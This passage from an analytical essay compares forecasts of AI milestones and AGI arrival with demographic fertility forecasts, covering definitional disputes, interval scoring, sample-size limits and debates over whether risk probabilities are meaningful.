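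The chip supply has a few years of inertia, which is enough for a forecast date that is close. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and developers will presumably train the models of 2027 on chips that they already have or have ordered. Nearly all the uncertainty about that date therefore comes from algorithms and from the amount of compute required. For a date in the 2040s, the data centers now under construction provide almost no information. Companies can also move chips from serving customers to training a new model, whereas no one can change the ages of people already alive.

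### One arrival instead of many countries

The UN can forecast the rest of Mozambique's fertility decline because dozens of other countries have completed theirs. AI forecasters have no completed cases, because transformative AI can arrive only once and hasn't yet. The best substitute is probably individual tasks, because AI has already matched people at many of them.

Cotra used a task this way in 2020. She argued against the genome anchor, one of her lower estimates of the compute required, by noting that nobody had trained a model to learn new video games as fast as a person. In January 2026 she gave AI an 80% chance of playing a game like Pokémon, without special training, as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. She graded this and nine other forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence. By June, Anthropic's Fable model had finished Pokémon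 FireRed in about 50 hours, close to the time a child would need.

Cotra estimates that a child's brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, or nearly 2 × 10^20 FLOP over 50 hours. She estimates that a frontier model uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token (a word or part of one). Fable would have had to process about 450 million tokens to match the child's computation, and Cotra thinks Fable was significantly more efficient than the child.

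This is weaker support for the genome anchor than it seems, because FireRed is more than twenty years old and the internet is full of guides to it. Cotra's harder forecast was about Slay the Spire 2, a new game that the AI was not supposed to have read about in training. In one project, AI agents won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two difficulty levels higher, even with software built specially for the game. Her evidence from 2020 is therefore weaker than it was, but it still has some weight.

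Tasks have two other weaknesses as a substitute for countries. First, Cotra notes that she chose hers partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. The UN's sample of fertility recoveries had a similar selection bias. Second, a general-purpose model improves at many tasks at once, so forecasts about different tasks tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors of ten forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them gives about as much information as two independent results.

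Past technologies are another possible set of cases. The leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold annually. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extends this trend to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. It acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but says AI could be the exception because in principle it can do everything. The history of other technologies can't settle whether AI is an exception, because the forecast is, in part, meant to determine whether AI can do everything.

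### What counts as an arrival

Demographers disagree more about numbers than about definitions. In many poorer countries, birth rates come from household surveys and statistical models. *A harmonized dataset of education- and age-specific fertility rates for DHS countries* compares its estimates with the UN's 2024 figures, and only about 85% of the UN's birth rates by age fell inside the paper's 95% intervals. This disagreement makes fertility forecasts for those countries harder to score, but both sources define a birth rate the same way, and a better survey would bring their estimates closer together.

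AI forecasters often disagree about what they are forecasting. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date for AGI of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. Neither named a test, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds that no generally accepted one exists. AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, but by others it still lacks essential abilities. In mid-2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for a "general" one.

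Narrower milestones are easier to judge. The table combines Cotra's August grades with the AGI Society's review of the evidence.

| Milestone | Status by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Solving the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Reached in July, when several systems got full marks |
| Playing Pokémon about as well as a ten-year-old | Reached by June |
| Solving a Millennium Prize Problem | Announced but not settled: in September OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem |
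| Writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, from scratch | Disputed, because AI finds the proofs but may not explain them well enough |
| Organising a child's birthday party | Unclear, with no documented case |
| Organising a wedding for 100 guests | Not reached |
| AGI | Disputed, with no agreed test |

Outsiders could check the results of the milestones that AI has clearly reached, such as a marked exam or a finished game. Numerical scores are not always as clear. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI explores unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

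A measure of AI ability can also stop working as AI improves, whereas a census works as well for a billion people as for a million. In January, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately. By early March her median already looked too low. Her follow-up post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, explains that METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time.

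Forecasters can avoid some of this by fixing the test in advance. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, did this when they bet on how fast AI is improving. They listed ten tasks and appointed a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if the chance of success is above about 91%.

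A clear test may not mean much, though. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, but they thought such exams could not even show whether AI would replace workers. They later argued, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over many years. If that is right, governments could not use even a perfect forecast of AGI's arrival to work out when to expect those effects.

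### How much one outcome can show

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals miss one time in five, so a single result proves little. In August 2026 the AI Futures team published three 80% intervals for the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 80% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 to April 2030 | about 3 years |
| Halstead | January 2027 to January 2050 | 23 years |
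| Lifland | June 2027 to October 2070 | about 43 years |

An arrival in 2029 would fall inside all three intervals and give Kokotajlo the best interval score by far, since his interval is the narrowest. An arrival in January 2033 would put Halstead first, with a score of 23 against about 31 for Kokotajlo and 43 for Lifland. The ranking depends on one date, so it would show who did best this time but not whose intervals are generally sound.

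According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and none did. Todd gave such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and OpenAI announced a proposed proof in September 2026. These outcomes don't show that either forecast was unsound, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen two times in five, and events with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen.

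Statisticians need many results to identify a bad forecaster. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent 80% intervals, there is still about a 3% chance that five or fewer will contain the outcome. Suppose a reviewer becomes suspicious at five or fewer, or at an equally unlikely count for a longer record. The last column gives the chance of catching an overconfident forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time.

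| Independent intervals | Suspicious result | Chance for a calibrated forecaster | Chance for the overconfident one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 hits or fewer | 3% | 37% |
| 20 | 12 hits or fewer | 3% | 58% |
| 50 | 34 hits or fewer | 3% | 90% |

Demographers can check their projections against hundreds of results for individual countries, though these are correlated and so amount to far fewer independent tests. AI forecasters could collect fifty results by publishing intervals for many short-term quantities, such as benchmark scores, revenue and compute, but these are also correlated. Good results would show skill at forecasting those quantities. They would be weaker evidence of skill at forecasting when an AI milestone will arrive, because a forecaster can predict next year's compute perfectly and still misjudge how much the milestone needs.

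### When demographers run out of data

An AI forecaster could reply that demographers lose most of these advantages as soon as a country leaves the range of past experience. Only a handful of places have had fertility below 1.0. The accounting identity still holds there, but it can't be used to predict whether fertility will recover. Inertia doesn't help either, because it determines how many women there are, not how many children they have. The UN's forecasters had to make an assumption about recovery, much as AI forecasters choose a compute requirement, and their assumptions for East Asia were badly wrong.

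That is fair as far as it goes. The difference is how soon demographers could see the mistake. With the values from the UN's 2010 edition, a country in the recovery phase at 1.2 children per woman has an expected rate five years later of

2.1 − 0.9 × 0.906 ≈ 1.28

and a 95% interval from about 1.11 to 1.46. If the rate falls to 1.0 instead, birth registers reveal the miss within five years, decades before it has much effect on the total population. The demographer also knows what to do with the news. Apart from a few deaths and some migration, every birth that didn't happen means one fewer ten-year-old in ten years.

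AI forecasters sometimes get surprising news even sooner than demographers do. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic surprised the AI Futures team within three months of its August forecast. But the news did not lead directly to a new arrival date. Filtering its simulations gave the team a median of February 2027, which moved later when the team also required the simulations to match the smaller speed-up it estimated for May. Extending staff members' own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028. Two demographers who received the same news about births would make nearly the same correction for the next ten years.

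### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can also alter the outcome. China adopted its one-child policy in 1980 partly because of long-range projections by the missile scientist Song Jian, which showed the population growing enormously if families stayed large. The growth did not happen, but that doesn't make the projections wrong, because they assumed large families. It also doesn't show that the policy worked, because Chinese fertility had already fallen steeply during the 1970s.

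The problem is worse for AI forecasts. In November Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development, and in the same post urged the whole industry to pause. If companies do pause, nobody will know whether the date was right. The forecast could also lead investors or rival governments to speed up development.

Some AI forecasters also control the outcome. OpenAI's compute projection is a plan by the company that will buy the chips, whereas UN analysts don't decide how many children people have. A commenter on the essay at AI as Normal Technology argued that AI also has no baseline that assumes nobody intervenes. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody will try to deflect one, and the effect of carbon emissions as if nobody will cut them, but companies make AI systems more controllable as an ordinary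 part of building a product. Demographers can calculate how the population would change if birth rates stayed where they are.

### Does an arrival date deserve a probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which they think are far too unreliable to guide policy. They see three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic: counting similar past events, as car insurers do, deriving the number from a trustworthy theory, or appealing to personal judgement. Asteroid researchers combine the first two. They have records of thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate the frequency of large impacts that nobody has seen.

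Narayanan and Kapoor find neither kind of support for AI. They say that estimates of the compute needed for AGI that are based on the human brain rest on far weaker assumptions than anything in asteroid research. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that deaths caused by today's AI would not produce a useful trend, because they are few and future systems will be different. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

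A good track record could show whose judgement to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. With a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about a hundred million.

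This part of the argument doesn't apply to current forecasts of arrival dates, because their probabilities are not tiny. Reviewers can identify poor forecasters much sooner from probabilities like the AI Futures team's 35% to 65% than from tiny ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of well-defined milestones, since success on some is evidence of skill on others. Their objection about missing theory does apply, because estimates of the compute requirement still rest mostly on judgement.

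Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) that the alternative to numbers is vaguer language. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk "negligible" and claim that restricting AI would probably increase it, which raises the question of how much. She also argues that forecasts are useful for events with no obvious precedent because they show how opinion moves. On Metaculus, the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers printed contradictory predictions. Russia invaded on 24 February. Hickman chose this one success after the fact, so it illustrates a useful forecast but doesn't show how often forecasters produce one.

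Another advantage of numbers is that readers can check them for consistency, as Hickman's own example happens to show. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, gives a huge cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's stated total. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had said "very unlikely" each time.

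In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) grants that expert guesses may be the best evidence available. But he says policymakers need not ask only for probabilities, and he recommends other ways of handling uncertainty. Forecasters of arrival dates could start by reporting their disagreements instead of averaging them. The August forecasts of the Automated Coder put the 90th percentile at 2030, 2050 and 2070, and a reader learns more from seeing all three than from any single date between them.
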